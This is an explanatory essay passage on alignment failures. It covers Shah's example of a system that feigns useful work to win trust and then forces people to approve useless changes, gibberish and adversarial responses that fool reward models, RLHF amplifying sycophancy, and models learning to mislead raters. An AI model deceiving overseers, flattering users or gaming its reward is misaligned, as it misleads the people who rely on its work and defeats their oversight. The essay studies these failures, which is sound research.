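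Rohin Shah later argued, in *Pop quiz*, that one often can't sort failures this way. He described an AI system that writes changes to a program and earns a reward whenever human programmers approve one. The programmers judge every change correctly during training, but once the system is in use, it forces people to spend their days approving useless changes. In a group of more than ten alignment researchers, most called this outer misalignment. When he added that the system had written useful changes during training only to win people's trust, almost everyone called it inner misalignment. The second story only adds detail to the first, so the answers are inconsistent.

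The difficulty is defining $L$ on inputs that nobody labelled. The system departed from its objective if that objective was a programmer's honest judgement of the change, but if it was the act of approval, the system achieved it and the objective was wrong. The training history is the same in both cases. One reader of the essay objected that it makes no sense to classify failures by a reward nobody gave, because that reward cannot have influenced the system.

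The same objection applies to annotators who follow texture, since all the labels they recorded were correct. Shah also considers a criterion that looks only at feedback on the actual training data. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes classifying failures by whether incorrect training rewards or the learner's own tendencies contributed more. The essay *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* takes the opposite view, that a failure to generalise from training to use is always an outer failure if the optimiser worked as intended.

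| Criterion | Annotators follow shape | Annotators follow texture |
|---|---|---|
| What the annotators would have recorded in use | Robustness | Specification |
| Whether the actual training labels were right | Robustness | Robustness |
| Whether wrong labels caused the failure | Robustness | Robustness |
| Every failure to generalise is an outer failure | Specification | Specification |

Only the first criterion separates the two cases. Developers can use it to predict whether more labels from the usual annotators will help, which is what they need to know. It explains little about why the student failed, because the same data produced the same student in both cases. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* also takes a practical approach and recommends deciding in advance which problems the reward should prevent and which the training process should prevent.

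Even when much is known about a model's training, it can be unclear whether a failure came from distribution shift or from the specification. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen few harmful questions in training and had learned to be informative whatever the question. However, OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved the answer. One of the model's developers guessed that labellers had disagreed about such answers. A sample of the labellers' judgements on harmful questions would help to decide between the explanations.

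### Adversarial training and shifts in the data

Adversarial training affects only the learning error, since it copies the recorded labels to altered inputs. It may not help with other changes in the inputs, because earlier work by Moayeri and colleagues found that it can make a model rely more on misleading features. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang worked out when this happens in a simple model.

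In their model, a core feature always agrees with the label, while a second feature agrees with it only part of the time. In photographs of birds, for example, the core feature might be the bird's appearance, and the second might be whether the background is water or land. They train a linear classifier, alter the training data to attack that classifier, and train another classifier on the altered data. They then test both classifiers on data where the second feature is no longer related to the label.

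Data altered under an $\ell_2$ limit generally made the second classifier less accurate on the test. Data altered under an $\ell_\infty$ limit made it more accurate when the background was only moderately correlated with the label, or when the correlation was strong but the core feature was easier to classify by. When the correlation was strong and the background was easier to classify by, both kinds of altered data made it less accurate.

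A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, and the background feature averages 2 in the direction of whichever background the picture shows. If the background matches the class 60% of the time, the background feature averages $2\times(0.6-0.4)=0.4$ in the direction of the correct label. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1 reduces each feature's average by 0.1, which is 10% for the core feature and 25% for the background feature, so the new classifier relies more on the core feature. If the background matches 95% of the time, the background feature averages 1.8 and loses less than 6%, so the new classifier relies more on the background.

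Experiments with standard adversarial training gave the same pattern, but they used synthetic data with two features. Wang, Pan and Wang point out that it is hard to measure how separable the features of real photographs are, so we can't yet use the result to predict what adversarial training will do to a particular image classifier.

### Reward models as students of human raters

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to a prompt $x$, and a reward model learns to give each response $y$ a score $r(x,y)$, with higher scores for preferred responses. Developers usually assume that raters choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

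The reward model is a student whose input is a prompt with two responses. Its answer $S$ is the response it scores higher, $L$ is the response raters would choose, and $T$ is the response the developer intends to count as better.

Training the language model against these scores is an attack in Ma and Ying's sense, even if nobody wants to cause mistakes, because it uses $\mu$ and $S$ to produce a new distribution of inputs. Here $\mu$ is the distribution of responses before RLHF. In the idealised form analysed by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, RLHF returns

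$$\nu_\beta(y\mid x)\propto \mu(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. If the scores lie within a range of width $B$, no response becomes more than $e^{\beta B}$ times as likely. This is a density-ratio attack, but the ratio can be enormous. For $\beta=1$ and $B=10$ it can reach about 22,000.

A simpler procedure generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. An error that almost never matters on $\mu$ can then determine which response is returned under $\nu$. Suppose one response in 10,000 is bad but outscores all good ones. The procedure returns a bad response 1% of the time with $N=100$ and 63% of the time with $N=10{,}000$.

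### Errors of the reward model

A rater would reject some high-scoring responses at a glance. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. They used a fixed scheme to replace each word fragment that the attacking model produced with a different one, which turned its sentences into gibberish. The reward model scored the gibberish, and reinforcement learning adjusted the attacking model to raise the score.

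On 100 test prompts, the reward model gave answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 an average score of 17.5. Gibberish made with two replacement schemes averaged 33.6 and 43.8, and beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt in 97.6% and 100% of cases. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never beat the GPT-5 answer, so the reward model does not overrate everything unfamiliar, and the attack had to find particular patterns. Zhang, Huo and colleagues did not ask raters to compare the responses, but it is safe to assume that raters would prefer a readable answer, so the failure is a learning error.

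Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for bad responses in an attacking model's ordinary language. They rewarded the attacker for responses that the target reward model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, according to human and AI judges. Some of the winning responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

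They then added about 1,000 such responses to the training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before the language model began to exploit errors in the reward model. One would expect this improvement when the learning error dominates and new examples from $\nu$ carry the right labels. The result doesn't establish robustness to other attacks, such as optimised gibberish.

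### Errors of the raters

A reward model can also reproduce its raters perfectly and still cause harm. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer a response that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. The reward model learns a score difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. If the language model originally agreed with false beliefs half the time, optimisation with $\beta=5$ raises this to 88%, and with $\beta=10$ to 98%. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only give a more precise estimate of the 60%.

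Shapira and colleagues proved general versions of this result. They also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

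The percentages describe reward models, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from raters. Shapira and colleagues cite an analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters tended to favour responses that matched the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness. Recording error therefore probably contributes to the problem. To measure its share, raters would have to judge the same pairs of responses that the reward models scored.

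In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separated all three parts by comparing the correct answer with the judgement of a rater working under a time limit and with the reward used in training. They reported that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. In one experiment with questions about long texts, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after it.

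That finding is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found major bugs in the RLHF code that made the set-up unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, its results no longer supported the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

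This criticism applies less to the measurements from before RLHF. With three minutes per question, raters misjudged 41% to 43% of the original model's answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With ten minutes per program, they misjudged 31% of programs. On tasks this hard, the recording error can be large before any optimisation begins.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest another source of recording error. Stressful working conditions could change what raters reward, and raters who share those conditions might shift in the same direction. Averaging their ratings would then leave the bias in place, as it does when most annotators follow texture. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data yet.

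### Does an aligned system need adversarial robustness?

A public system needs to withstand attack if users try to make it misbehave. Alignment researchers disagree about whether a system with good aims also needs protection from its own search for good plans.

Those who think so point out that a planner searches for the plan with the highest estimated value. If the estimate is far too high for some bad plans, the search will tend to find them, even though exploiting errors is not its goal. Training may correct the errors the planner finds at the time, but a new environment can make others reachable.

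Critics reply that this picture assumes a system that searches blindly through all possible plans. They argue that a sensible agent builds on methods that have worked before and has no reason to look for flaws in its own judgement. It may even avoid kinds of search that tend to produce plans that only look good. On this view, a system that tries to defeat its own safeguards was already unsafe, and robustness would not be the right fix.

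An experiment by Bukharin and colleagues partly supports both sides. They used a large reward model as the standard of quality, trained a smaller one to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the smaller one for three times as long as gave the best quality. The language model's responses met their basic definition of a successful attack 7.6% of the time and a stricter one 1.3% of the time. A model trained to find errors succeeded every time by both definitions. Optimising for a high score is therefore much less damaging than searching for errors, but it can still find some.

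In Ma and Ying's terms, the disagreement is about the family of distributions that the system's own search can produce. A planner that considers a few familiar options needs a judge that is accurate on those options. But if the planner uses a learned score to compare millions of unusual plans, the judge must be accurate on the highest-scoring ones, which is close to adversarial robustness. A system with good aims could use either kind of search.

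### When the intention is indeterminate

The scheme assumes that the teacher's intention determines the right label for each input in use, or at least determines that the input belongs to the uncertain set. Sometimes the intention does neither. Suppose the teacher invents the word "dax" while looking at a textured square, without ever considering whether it refers to the shape or the texture. If asked whether a plain square is a dax, the teacher might confidently say yes or no, depending on which examples came just before.

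The texture student is wrong on two of the four inputs if the teacher labels by shape, and on none if the teacher labels by texture. If the developer puts plain squares and textured disks in the uncertain set, the student is right on all the remaining inputs. The student is the same in all three cases, and nothing in its training favours one verdict over the others.

Ngo expects this problem to grow as systems move further from their training conditions, because even the people who gave the original reward may then see many reasonable ways to extend it. A new label from the teacher may not reveal an intention the teacher already had. The teacher may be deciding for the first time, in which case the student can hardly have misunderstood what the teacher wanted.

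Disagreement among teachers also makes robustness scores harder to interpret. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that some tests of language models count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may reproduce such text without any attack. A low score then combines instability under attack with disagreement about what the model should do. They recommend testing specific kinds of harm separately, which makes it easier to choose cases where people agree on the right behaviour.
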